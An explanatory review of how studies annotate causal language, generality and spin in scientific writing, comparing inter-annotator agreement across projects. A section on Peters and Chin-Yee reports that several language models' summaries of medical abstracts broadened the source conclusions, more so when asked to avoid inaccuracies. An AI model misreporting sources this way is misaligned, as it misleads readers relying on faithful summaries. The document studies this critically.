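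Later projects merged the steps again. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) counts conditional claims as correlational because general readers often confuse the two. It finds causal claims in 31.0% of 81,132 abstract conclusions. *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomized trial of ways to word press releases, divides claims into "strongly causal" and "cautious".

Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, turned the labels from the original study and its replication into a benchmark for software. Because they reused existing labels, they report no agreement figure of their own. Each of the 663 items pairs a sentence from a press release with one from the abstract. The press release exaggerates in 144 pairs, understates in 113 and matches the abstract in 406. Each pair is classified by comparing the strength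 labels of its two sentences, so a doubtful label on either one can produce a false exaggeration or hide a real one.

Wright and Augenstein's best model reached an average F1 of 0.61 across the three answers. The models did worst when one sentence was directly causal and the other conditional. Inconsistent labels may be part of the reason. Wright and Augenstein appear to have converted "can" in the older labels to conditional causal, but they trained some of their models on Yu and colleagues' sentences, where "can" is labelled direct causal. If so, a model that learned those sentences' labels perfectly would get some of the test items wrong.

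### Forty-eight reviewers

In all these projects, annotators could rely heavily on particular words. For *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (2022), Haber, Wieten and colleagues instead had reviewers judge what a sentence implied. They took 65 non-randomized studies from each of 18 prominent medical and public health journals, 1,170 in all. The 48 reviewers, who all became co-authors, had graduate training in relevant fields, more than half of them in epidemiology. They received an hour of instruction, practised on training articles and discussed unclear points in an online group throughout the project.

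Two randomly chosen reviewers read each abstract independently. They looked for the sentence that linked the main exposure, such as a food or a drug, to the main outcome, and rated how strongly it implied a cause:

- **None:** the sentence does not imply a causal relationship in any way.
- **Weak:** it might imply one.
- **Moderate:** it mostly implies one.
- **Strong:** it clearly implies one.

A third reviewer then saw both ratings and decided on a final one. In the final ratings, 13.8% of the sentences had no causal implication, 34.2% a weak one, 33.2% a moderate one and 18.7% a strong one.

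The two independent reviewers gave the same rating in 35.1% of cases. They differed by one step in 41.2%, by two steps in 19.9% and by the full three steps in 3.8%. Alpha was 0.29 and rose to 0.41 when the calculation included the third reviewer, but that reviewer had seen the other two ratings and so was not independent.

Having 76% of the pairs within one step of each other is weak evidence of agreement, because a four-step scale leaves little room to be further apart. If two people assigned ratings at random, each using the four levels as often as they appear in the final ratings, they would match about 28% of the time and be within one step about 73% of the time. The independent ratings may have been more spread out than the final ones, which would make chance agreement somewhat lower. Even so, the trained reviewers' exact agreement was not far above chance.

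Reviewers agreed much more closely (alpha 0.70) when they rated how far an abstract's advice to readers depended on a causal relationship. But about two-thirds of the abstracts gave no advice, and reviewers marked these "not applicable". Much of the agreement was therefore probably about whether an abstract gave any advice.

In 44.5% of the abstracts that gave advice, the advice implied a cause more strongly than the sentence reporting the link. An abstract might say that napping "was associated with" better memory and then recommend that hospitals provide nap rooms. An annotator who reads only the finding could accept this abstract, while one who also reads the recommendation could mark it as an overclaim.

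### What "associate" implies

Haber and colleagues also had 47 reviewers rate individual words, with a few example phrases for each. "Cause" was the only word on which they came close to a consensus, but it was the main linking word in just 9 of the 1,170 abstracts. "Associate" was the main linking word in 535, and reviewers were split over it, with 26 thinking it had at least some causal implication and 21 thinking it had none.

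Context made "associate" sound more causal. In the final ratings, 79% of the sentences that used it as a linking word had at least a weak causal implication. The meaning of other words depends on grammar. "People who nap had lower stress" can describe a difference between two groups, while "napping lowered stress" presents napping as the cause. Many reviewers also had difficulty with findings of no effect. Under the guidelines, "napping did not improve memory" can still have a strong causal implication because it is a claim about whether napping affects memory.

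Word lists hide this kind of disagreement. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 60 studies in the medical journal *The BMJ* and listed causal and non-causal expressions. It classed "association" as non-causal, although 26 of Haber and colleagues' 47 reviewers would have objected to that. It put "independently associated" on an intermediate list of words that could suggest a cause in some contexts.

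The same review suggests why readers may suspect a causal meaning behind "association". Nineteen of the 60 abstracts avoided causal claims, but in 11 of those papers the full text pointed to a causal aim. For example, some authors used causal methods or discussed how the exposure could produce the outcome. Haber and colleagues found that "associate" was also the most frequent linking word in 105 randomized trials, where a causal conclusion would be justified. They suggest that scientists have used it so often in place of causal words that many researchers no longer believe it means only association.

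People without specialist training are also divided. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, showed 100 Americans sentences such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben", with invented words so that nobody could draw on medical knowledge. Participants could say that one thing caused the other, or that a third factor explained the link. A causal answer was chosen by 47% for plain "associated with", and by most when the sentence mentioned an increased or decreased risk. A headline that napping is "associated with a lower risk of memory loss" may therefore sound causal to most readers even though the writer has followed the usual advice.

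Writers may also benefit from ambiguous wording. In the experiment in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, participants rated a study's quality about half a point higher on a five-point scale when its abstract used ambiguous statistical language instead of openly causal language.

Haber and colleagues therefore treated the reviewers' disagreement as "a key result" of the study rather than as error. This was reasonable because they wanted to know how readers interpret these sentences, and a single corrected rating would have hidden how those interpretations varied. But some of the disagreement behind the low alpha may not reflect considered interpretation. Reviewers can also misread a sentence, pick different sentences from the same abstract, or interpret "might imply" and "mostly implies" differently. Haber and colleagues did not separate these causes or examine whether the evidence justified the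 claims, so their study measures disagreement about causal strength and not directly about overclaiming.

### Near-perfect agreement on German medical news

Four years earlier, a much smaller team had obtained very different figures. Buhse, Rahn and colleagues (2018), in *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, analysed 176 news reports from the website of *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, the official journal of the German Medical Association. They adapted the seven-step scale to German and reduced it to five categories, partly because their testers saw no difference between the German translations of "associated with" and "linked to".

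Buhse and colleagues defined most of their categories by signal words. Statements with "might", "could" or "may" were conditional, "can" had its own category, and causal statements with none of these verbs were unconditionally causal. Two raters labelled everything. Their kappa was 0.95 for headlines and averaged 0.97 for the news texts, study conclusions and press releases. A third person also rated the headlines, and including her ratings lowered the kappa for headlines to 0.69. Buhse and colleagues explain that she had missed the test phase and misunderstood one item in the instructions.

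They also admit that some headlines were open to interpretation. All three raters had classified "Coffee drinkers live longer" as unconditionally causal, but one of the researchers, Ingrid Mühlhauser, later read it as stating only an association. Her colleagues had presented the headline at two scientific conferences as an example of a causal claim, and nobody had objected.

Yu and colleagues would probably have agreed with Mühlhauser. Their guidelines give "Suicide risk greater for people living at higher elevations" as an example of a correlational statement. Like the coffee headline, it compares two groups and has no causal verb. Two projects that each had a kappa of 0.95 therefore put very similar sentences at opposite ends of the scale. The German project was not entirely consistent, since it classified "More birth complications on the weekend" as an association. "Nurses who nap have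 better memories" has the same form, so its label would depend on which project's annotators read it.

The projects also had different rules for texts that contradicted themselves. Sumner and colleagues recorded the strongest claim, while Buhse and colleagues recorded the weaker one if an article began with a causal statement and later toned it down. If a story opened with "naps improve memory" and ended with "the study shows only an association", the two teams' coders could follow their instructions and still label it differently.

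### Why agreement varies so much

The studies differ in many ways at once, so no single comparison can explain the gap between 0.29 and 0.95. The figures for several related tasks help to narrow it down:

| Study | Independent annotators per item | Categories | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 2 | 4, mostly tied to cue words | Kappa 0.95 |
| Buhse and colleagues, headlines | 2, then 3 | 5, mostly tied to signal words | Kappa 0.95, then 0.69 |
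| Haber and colleagues | 2, from a pool of 48 | 4, based on what the sentence implies | Alpha 0.29 |

The number of annotators cannot explain the gap by itself. Alpha reflects the average disagreement between annotators, so it does not automatically fall as more join. Each article in Haber and colleagues' study also had two independent ratings, the same number as each sentence in Yu and colleagues' test. But the same pair worked together throughout the German study and could develop shared habits, while Haber and colleagues kept drawing new pairs from 48 people in different fields and countries. A kappa from one pair measures how well those two people agree, but it is weak evidence of how well a new pair would agree.

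Shared training probably matters more. The two main German raters compared their first 15 sets of texts before continuing, and the rater who had missed the test phase agreed with them less on the same headlines. This is the closest these studies come to a controlled comparison, but it involves only one person and one misunderstood item. Training was not enough in Haber and colleagues' study, where reviewers had instruction, practice and months of discussion.

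Using fewer categories can improve agreement between annotators. Magnifico and Barbu (2025), in *Emerging categories in scientific explanations*, had 120 people sort sentences into six types of explanation. The annotators often confused types of similar causal strength, such as a plain cause and a cause with its mechanism. Merging the six types into three raised alpha to 0.667. This figure probably overstates agreement under the scheme, because the researchers had also removed outlying annotators and kept only the 272 best of 340 sentences.

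But the studies with high agreement had at least as many categories as Haber and colleagues, who used four. Merging those four would not have closed the gap either. If Haber and colleagues had asked only whether a sentence's causal implication was at least moderate, the 23.7% of reviewer pairs who were two or three steps apart would still have disagreed. So would the pairs split between "weak" and "moderate". Even if no pairs had split that way, kappa would have been only about 0.5.

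Annotators can also disagree when the question has a yes-or-no answer. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026), two people decided whether a text stated a causal link as a fact. Their kappa was 0.71 for explicit links and 0.70 for implicit ones. Webis' *Causality Detection*, an online catalogue of datasets, lists a similar kappa of 0.74 for a collection that separates sentences that assert a cause, sentences that deny one and sentences that do neither. Wührl and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of only 0.21 for causality, even though they were told that doubtful cases were usually correlations.

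The most convincing explanation is that the annotators were answering different questions. Finding "may" or "can" in a sentence takes little judgment, and two careful people will usually find the same word. To decide what the sentence implies, an annotator must also consider what the writer probably meant and how other readers would take it. Signal-word rules make labels repeatable, which is useful for counting changes between a paper and a press release. This is partly because the rules fix in advance the answers to questions readers disagree on, such as whether "associated with" implies a cause.

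Some of the remaining disagreement may come from carelessness rather than real ambiguity. *Causal Language in Post Titles Shapes Deeper Topological Structures of Online Conversations* (2026) comes close to attributing all of it to ambiguity. Its annotators checked 100 Reddit posts that software had already classified. Agreement was 71% on posts the software had labeled causal and 85% on the others. The researchers conclude that the disagreement is not random noise, because the majority label usually matched the software's. But a majority can be right even when the dissenter was careless. To show that the disputed posts were ambiguous, the researchers would need to have new annotators read them and see whether they disagreed on the same ones.

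### Finding a claim and grading it

Annotators can agree that a sentence makes a claim but disagree about what it claims. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction*, Verma, Lüking and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in computational linguistics to find claims in papers about sentiment analysis, the use of software to detect opinions in text. On 60 shared sentences, three annotators reached an alpha of 0.80 on whether a sentence contained a claim. The researchers excluded a fourth annotator from this figure because that person had worked on the guidelines.

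The annotators then split each claim into a subject, an object and the relation between them, such as "outperforms", "improves" or "requires". Alpha was 0.64 for subjects, 0.65 for objects and 0.46 for relations. The relation figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.66, but the drop from 0.80 is large.

Part of the drop comes from the list of 13 relations. In 56% of the disagreements about relations, at least one annotator had chosen "other". For the claim that one type of grammatical information "complements well with" another, the three annotators chose "other", "is suited for" and "is comparable to". They may have understood the sentence the same way but found no label that fitted. The relations are different kinds of assertion, not degrees of causal strength, so the study does not measure how well people grade causal claims. It does show that annotators can agree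 well on where the claims are without agreeing well on what they assert.

Raters also disagreed about causal strength in a study of medical guidelines. Wang, Wei and Labrecque (2026), in *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, applied Haber and colleagues' scale to 300 statements from diabetes guidelines and to the studies they cited. The raters specialized in causal inference and had clear criteria, including the earlier reviewers' ratings of individual words, but disagreement was "still common". Strength was harder to judge than whether a statement was causal at all. The main text gives no kappa, so it doesn't show whether the word ratings improved on the earlier alpha of 0.29.

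After settling their differences, the raters classified 114 of the 300 statements as causal. In 31 of these (27%), the guideline implied a cause more strongly than any study it cited, which Wang and colleagues call a "causal language jump". For example, a cited article said that pain "can lead to" sleep deprivation, and the guideline listed sleep deprivation among the "physical consequences of pain". The raters judged the article's wording moderate and the guideline's strong. On Yu and colleagues' scale, "can lead to" is already a direct causal claim, so there would be no jump.

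A jump need not be an overclaim relative to the evidence. In another example, a guideline said that a trial had found increases in quit rates when diabetes clinics offered help to stop smoking, which the raters considered strongly causal. The cited article said only that the programme "was associated with" a near quadrupling of smokers' chances of long-term success, which they rated as moderate. But the study was a randomized trial, which can support a causal conclusion, so the evidence may well have justified the guideline's stronger wording. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some jumps are legitimate, for example when several studies together support a stronger conclusion than any one of them, and that their ratings cannot identify which ones.

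Annotators can tell such cases apart by comparing a claim's wording with the method behind it instead of with the source's wording. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) tries this in a pilot study of research on the inner workings of AI models. It grades both the claim and the method on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's scale, which rises from observed associations to the effects of interventions to what would have happened otherwise. There is a gap when the claim ranks above the method. The annotators were language models that had probably all learned from the same research literature, so the researchers treat agreement among them as a check on consistency, not as proof that the grades are right. For a partial check on accuracy, they had people review about 25 of the claims.

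## Generality

The scope of a claim is the range of people, things, times and conditions it covers. "Napping improves memory" is a causal claim with a very wide scope. Even if the invented study had been a randomized trial, it would have tested 1,200 nurses in one city with one memory test, and the claim includes none of these limits.

Writers often leave the scope of a claim unstated. A quantifier, such as "all", "most" or "40% of", indicates how many cases a claim covers, and a generalization without one is called a generic. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, give the example "parental warmth is protective". This could mean that warmth helps nearly every child, or that children with warm parents do slightly better on average. It also doesn't specify what warmth protects children from, or in which families. Two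 annotators who interpret the sentence differently may disagree about whether it overclaims, even when they compare it with the same study.

### How many cases a generic covers

DeJesus, Callanan, Solis and Gelman examined nearly 1,150 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016 and found generic language in 89% of the research summaries (UC Santa Cruz, 2019). Callanan distinguished describing how the five-year-olds in one study behaved from stating how five-year-olds behave in general. She objected to implying that all children behave in a certain way when most developmental research covers white, middle-class children.

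Everyday generics vary widely in how many exceptions they allow. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* notes that "ants are insects" has no exceptions, "tigers have stripes" has a few, "ducks lay eggs" is false of about half of all ducks, and "sharks attack people" may be false of 99% of sharks. In an earlier experiment that it cites, people accepted 96% of generics like the tiger example, 85% of those like the duck example and 77% of those like the shark example. People therefore disagree about generics even when the facts are familiar.

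People also accept a generic as true when it holds for fewer cases than they would infer from reading it. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) describes experiments from 2010 in which Cimpian and colleagues used sentences about invented creatures, such as "Lorches have purple feathers". Participants who read only the sentence inferred that over 90% of lorches had purple feathers, but participants often judged it true when fewer than half did. A researcher could therefore write "naps improve memory" after finding a benefit in a minority of nurses, and readers could take it to mean that naps improve memory in nearly everyone.

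In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) tested what evidence people want before they accept a generic. They showed 175 Belgian psychology students how common a feature was in two groups of fictional aliens, then asked them to rate how justifiable a generic about one of the groups was, from −3 to 3. Ratings depended most on how common the feature was in the group the generic described. They averaged 1.40 when the feature was common, −0.16 when about half the group had it and −1.31 when it was rare.

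In that middle range, the students' ratings typically varied by about one point around an average close to zero, so some leaned towards accepting the generic and others towards rejecting it. Students were slightly more willing to accept the generic when the feature was dangerous rather than harmless, but only in this range. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, likewise found that danger makes generics easier to accept, but by less than earlier work may have suggested.

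The students knew exactly how many aliens had each feature, but annotators of scientific claims often don't have the equivalent figure, because many studies report only an average difference between groups. If the nurses who nap score two points higher on average, napping could help all of them a little or a few of them a lot. The findings of *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, another set of experiments, imply that people may share fewer judgments about which generics are true than researchers often assume.

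### Counting markers in 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for changes in wording between a scientific text and a language model's summary of it, which let them avoid asking how many cases a generic covers. They collected 100 abstracts from medical journals, 100 from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full medical articles. Ten models produced 4,300 summaries of the abstracts, and some of them also produced 600 summaries of the articles.

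Coders classed a text's conclusion as "generalized" if its claims about results contained at least one of three markers, and as "restricted" otherwise.

| Marker | Wording in the source | Wording in the summary | Why it counts as broader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced, aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots than enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" | It hides differences between individuals |
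| Present tense | Coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them | It extends the result beyond the people studied |
| Recommendation | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" | The diet "should be considered" | The researchers may have held back for lack of evidence |

Peters and Chin-Yee counted an overgeneralization when the source had a restricted conclusion and the summary had a generalized one. Two experts in text analysis and science communication coded the texts. A third researcher applied the same criteria to 100 of them without knowing where each came from. Peters and Chin-Yee report kappas from 0.79 to 0.95 and say that the coders settled their disagreements by discussion. The 100 texts were only about 2% of the total, and the article doesn't give a kappa for each marker, but agreement was clearly high,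 since the 95% confidence interval for the lowest kappa starts at 0.70.

The six models tested in March 2025 summarized the medical abstracts but not those from the general science journals. The table shows the percentage of medical abstracts for which a model introduced a generalized conclusion.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
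|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Twenty of the 100 abstracts already had a generalized conclusion, so 80% was the highest possible score. When told to avoid inaccuracies, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of the other 80. Across the models that received more than one prompt, this request roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with a plain request, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies could have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this.

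Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three chatbots' summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the chatbots' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. This comparison is demanding because the experts were writing for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press officers may have stronger incentives to exaggerate.

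Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. On the medical abstracts with a plain request, the net increase in generalized conclusions was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 for GPT-4 Turbo and 45 for ChatGPT-4o, but only 21 for ChatGPT-4.5. It rose from 31 to 69 between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.3. For Claude it rose from −1 to 20 over three versions, although none of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts in the main analysis.

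All these rates describe models from 2023 to early 2025. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested two later models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but had them rate single sentences, not write summaries. The models and 432 people rated how widely generics such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" applied. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's and DeepSeek-V3.1's were 0.53 points higher, while psychologists' and biomedical researchers' ratings were 0.32 and 0.48 points lower.

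Peters and colleagues also asked which of four wordings would best report a significant result with a medium effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", 52% of the time, while 6% of the people who made a choice did. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it only 4% of the time, even though it had given generics the highest ratings for generality. A model's ratings therefore don't reliably predict which wording it prefers. Neither result measures how often current models broaden conclusions when they summarize.

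### What the markers detect

Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with their source texts and did not assess whether the broader claims were warranted. They acknowledge that science depends on generalizing from samples and that the public wants to know what results mean for people now. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the text's conclusions, so any broadening is a fault.

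This is a good reason to count the changes, but a claim that is broader than its source isn't necessarily an overclaim if other evidence supports it. The same is true of a diabetes guideline that moves from correlation to causation. If a model summarizes one trial as "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" and many other large trials support that sentence, the model has misreported the trial, but its readers haven't been misled about statins.

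As in the press-release studies, overclaims already in the source are not counted. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 had a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of these came from medical journals, and the other 88 came from the 100 general science abstracts. A summary of any of those 88 could not count as an overgeneralization, however far its conclusion went beyond the study.

Hedged generics also count as generalized. The coffee summary received the label even though it began with "The results suggest". Peters and Chin-Yee argue that hedges do not solve the problem, because the original researchers may have avoided the broader claim for lack of evidence. This makes sense if scope and certainty are separate, since "Naps may improve memory" is tentative but still about people in general. However, readers do not separate the two entirely. Participants in the 2026 study overall rated hedged findings 0.30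 points lower for generality than bare generics. A measure that ignores hedges therefore treats some sentences as equally broad when readers do not.

The most questionable choice is letting a change from "was" to "is" be enough to trigger the label. One abstract reported that among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with less obesity-related cancer than no surgery. DeepSeek's summary kept the population and the comparison but used "is associated". Peters and Chin-Yee defend the rule by arguing that a past-tense result refers to a particular sample, while the present tense extends it to the here and now. They add that leading medical journals already prefer the past tense.

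Tense appears to have determined nearly every judgment of overgeneralization. Peters and Chin-Yee break down their results by marker for the older models, in eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of overgeneralizations equals the number of changes from past to present tense. This is because a generic is by definition in the present tense, and a recommendation such as "should be considered" normally is too. A text with either marker will therefore almost always have the present-tense marker as well.

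As a result, some changes in scope went uncounted. Given a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo turned a non-generic claim into a generic in 51 summaries, but Peters and Chin-Yee counted only 41 overgeneralizations. At least ten of the 51 source texts presumably already had a present-tense claim, so their conclusions were "generalized" from the start. New recommendations appeared in only 0.5% to 5% of summaries.

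It matters, then, whether readers notice tense. Clelland and Haigh showed 101 adults 18 health headlines, each in one of three versions, and asked what share of the group would benefit:

| Version | Example | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | "Plasma Therapy Helps Critically Ill Covid-19 Patients" | 54% |
| Past tense | "Plasma Therapy Helped Critically Ill Covid-19 Patients" | 55% |
| With "some" | "Plasma Therapy Helps Some Critically Ill Covid-19 Patients" | 50% |

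The past tense made no significant difference to these estimates, or to how important or widely applicable the findings seemed. Adding "some" lowered the estimates slightly. Clelland and Haigh conclude that writers who want to limit a claim must do so explicitly.

Some readers are more sensitive to tense than others. Participants in the 2026 study rated past-tense findings 0.36 points lower for generality than generics overall, but the drop was about half a point larger for psychologists than for laypeople. The setting may matter too. In some of DeJesus and colleagues' experiments, people rated generic and past-tense summaries as equally important when they saw one at a time, but not when they compared the two side by side. Coders looking for tense will notice a change that most readers of a press release would miss. *Generics in science communication* warns that the past tense may not reliably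 stop laypeople from overgeneralizing.

This weakens Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation that developers add hidden instructions to make models summarize results in the past tense. Such instructions would lower the measured rate almost automatically, but laypeople might take away much the same message. They also wouldn't restore details that a summary leaves out. For example, one trial compared dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, with a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary was that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. Changing "is" to "was" would still leave out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

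### Judging generality directly

When Wührl and colleagues asked annotators directly which finding in a pair was more general, kappa was only 0.20. It ranged from 0.16 in psychology to 0.24 in biology.

An example in Wührl and colleagues' instructions shows how different this task was from counting markers. It compares "Dietary magnesium potentially has health benefits" with a sentence reporting that magnesium in the diet "had a positive influence" on the participants' overall health. The instructions give the correct answer as "the same level of generality", since both sentences are about dietary magnesium and health in general. But the first sentence is a generic in the present tense, and the second is in the past tense. If a model had written the first as a summary of the second, Peters and Chin-Yee's rules would make it an overgeneralization.

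The two sets of instructions also cover different changes. Wührl and colleagues wanted annotators to notice when a report changed who or what a claim was about, such as by generalizing from fathers to parents, or from a lower risk of stroke and heart failure to "many health benefits". Annotators need some knowledge of how the categories relate to detect these changes, and two findings can differ in several ways at once. Suppose a paper reports that naps improved nurses' memory for names, and a news story says that naps improve memory in night-shift nurses. The story covers fewer nurses but more kinds of memory. The published instructions have no rule for weighing one difference against the other, so two careful annotators could choose different answers.

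Annotators may also confuse how broad a claim is with how widely they believe the finding holds. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings of generality cannot fully separate the two. An annotator who knows that magnesium affects most people similarly might see little difference between a claim about the participants and a claim about everyone.

Wührl and colleagues' data are still somewhat informative despite these problems. In their combined labels, 67% of tweets were more general than the paper's finding and 17% were less general. For news stories, the figures were 43% and 29%. Random errors would be unlikely to produce the large gap for tweets, so the gap is reasonable evidence that tweets broaden findings. It is much less certain whether a particular tweet does so, because the annotators agreed so little.

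The kappas of 0.20 and 0.79 or more are not a controlled comparison, because both the annotators and the tasks differed. Wührl and colleagues' crowdworkers compared findings that were already close in content, while Peters and Chin-Yee's specialists coded whole summaries. The tasks differ so much that better training alone would probably not close the gap. Peters and Chin-Yee's coders could look for a present-tense verb, a missing quantifier or a "should". They did not have to decide whether parents are a broader group than fathers, or whether memory for names matters less than memory in general.

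A rule about surface wording can therefore raise agreement by changing what the label measures. The high kappa shows that coders could find the markers reliably, but not that the markers indicate how general a claim is. In Wührl and colleagues' example, a paper reports that disordered eating "was more prevalent" in children whose fathers talked about weight. If a summary changed only "fathers" to "parents" and kept the past tense, two coders using the marker rules would probably agree that its conclusion was still restricted, even though it now covered mothers, whom the paper's finding did not mention.

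## Spin and claims that outrun the evidence

An annotator can find a causal verb or a missing quantifier by reading a sentence, but has to read the study to decide whether its results support the sentence. Medical researchers, who have a lot of experience with such judgments, use the term "spin" for reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than they are, intentionally or not.

Suppose a hospital runs a randomized trial to test whether nap rooms improve nurses' memory. Memory scores hardly differ between the two groups, but the nurses with nap rooms report better moods. The researchers write that "nap rooms improved mood in these nurses". The sentence names the right group, uses the past tense and makes a causal claim that a randomized trial can support. Readers can see the problem only if they know that the trial was meant to test memory.

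### How researchers classify spin

Before a trial starts, researchers usually name a primary outcome, the main test of the treatment. Anything else they measure is a secondary outcome. The distinction matters because researchers who measure twenty things will probably find a difference in at least one by chance.

In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Boutron, Dutton and colleagues examined trials whose primary outcome was statistically nonsignificant, meaning chance could easily explain the difference between the groups. They defined spin as reporting that highlights a benefit despite such a result, or distracts readers from that result, whatever the writer's motive. This gives raters a fixed starting point, because they know the main test did not show a benefit and can look for wording that suggests it did.

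Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, applied this approach to 93 heart trials from six leading journals. They looked for three strategies:

- Writers draw attention to a significant result other than the primary outcome. It may be a secondary outcome, a result in one subgroup of patients, or an improvement over time within the treated group, which proves little because patients often recover anyway.
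- Writers treat a nonsignificant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well, or that a treatment does no harm.
- Writers stress the treatment's benefits, with or without admitting that the primary outcome was nonsignificant.

Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to articles that pool the results of earlier studies. *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses was developed* lists 39 types of spin in such articles and sorts them into misleading reporting, misleading interpretation and inappropriate extrapolation. An example of inappropriate extrapolation is a review that covers a whole class of drugs but claims that one particular drug works.

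In *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015) found that causal language was the most common type of spin, appearing in 53% of 128 abstracts. They counted even hedged claims, such as that surgical experience "could shorten" an operation, but they did not count causal language as spin if the researchers had used certain statistical methods designed to support causal conclusions. The same sentence can therefore be spin in one article and acceptable in another, which cannot happen on a scale based only on wording.

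Yavchitz and colleagues asked 122 members of Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews, to rank 21 types of spin in abstracts by how likely each seemed to distort a reader's interpretation. The members put unsupported recommendations for clinical practice first, followed by misleading titles and selective reporting. The ranking reflects expert opinion, since nobody measured how readers reacted to each type.

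Researchers also grade the conclusion of an article as a whole, but they do not all use the same definitions:

| Level of spin | Khan and colleagues, randomized trials | Lazarus and colleagues, non-randomized studies |
|---|---|---|
| High | No acknowledgement of the nonsignificant primary outcome, no uncertainty and no call for further trials | No uncertainty and no call for further trials |
| Moderate | No acknowledgement, but some uncertainty or a call for further trials | Some uncertainty or a call for further trials |
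| Low | Acknowledgement, or uncertainty and a call for further trials | Uncertainty and a call for further trials |

Khan and colleagues found high spin in 5% of abstract conclusions, while Lazarus and colleagues found it in 48%. They examined very different studies, but they also defined high spin very differently. Khan and colleagues' spin levels also overlap. A conclusion that is tentative and calls for more trials but never mentions the disappointing primary outcome fits both "moderate" and "low".

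### One abstract, several verdicts

Koroleva and Paroubek (2018) planned to build software that detects spin. In *Annotating Spin in Biomedical Scientific Publications*, they show how an annotator would proceed by working through the abstract of a cancer trial that compared surgery alone with "treatment A". Surgeons removed the whole tumour in 81.9% of patients who had treatment A and 66.7% of those who had surgery alone. Cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in 61.4% and 76.5%, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant.

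The difference in survival was not statistically significant. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients died, was 0.84, so the best estimate was a 16% lower death rate with treatment A. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 1.35, so the data were compatible with anything from a 48% lower rate to a 35% higher one. According to the abstract, the trial showed a significantly higher rate of complete removal but "failed to demonstrate a survival benefit". Only the body of the article identifies survival as the primary outcome.

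Koroleva and Paroubek make three checks. They record incomplete reporting because the abstract does not identify the primary outcome, and correct reporting of the survival result because the abstract gives it. They also record a focus on secondary outcomes, which is a form of spin, because the abstract puts survival after the two significant results. Under their rule, the primary outcome should come first whether or not it is significant.

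Another careful rater could accept the conclusion, because it gives both the good and bad results in one sentence and exaggerates neither. But Khan and colleagues' list includes conclusions that acknowledge the primary outcome but emphasize other significant results, so the rater still has to decide whether mentioning the tumour result first is emphasis or just word order.

This abstract would pass under the checklist that Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026) used in *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*. Their checklist also has an item for focusing on significant secondary outcomes, but it applies only if the abstract omits the primary outcome in favour of a secondary one. This abstract reports the primary outcome, survival.

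Raters who agree that the conclusion contains spin could still disagree about how much. The spin is low under Khan and colleagues' definitions because the conclusion acknowledges the survival result. But the conclusion, as Koroleva and Paroubek reproduce it, expresses no uncertainty and does not call for further trials, so the spin would be high under Lazarus and colleagues' definitions.

Raters could also disagree because they hold different medical opinions. One may value complete removal of a tumour in itself, while another may value it only as a sign that patients will live longer, which the trial did not show. Raters also need to know enough statistics to recognize spin that sounds modest. For example, a conclusion that survival was "similar" in the two groups would have been a stronger claim than the original, because the trial did not rule out a large difference in either direction,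 but it might have looked more cautious.

### Spin or incomplete reporting

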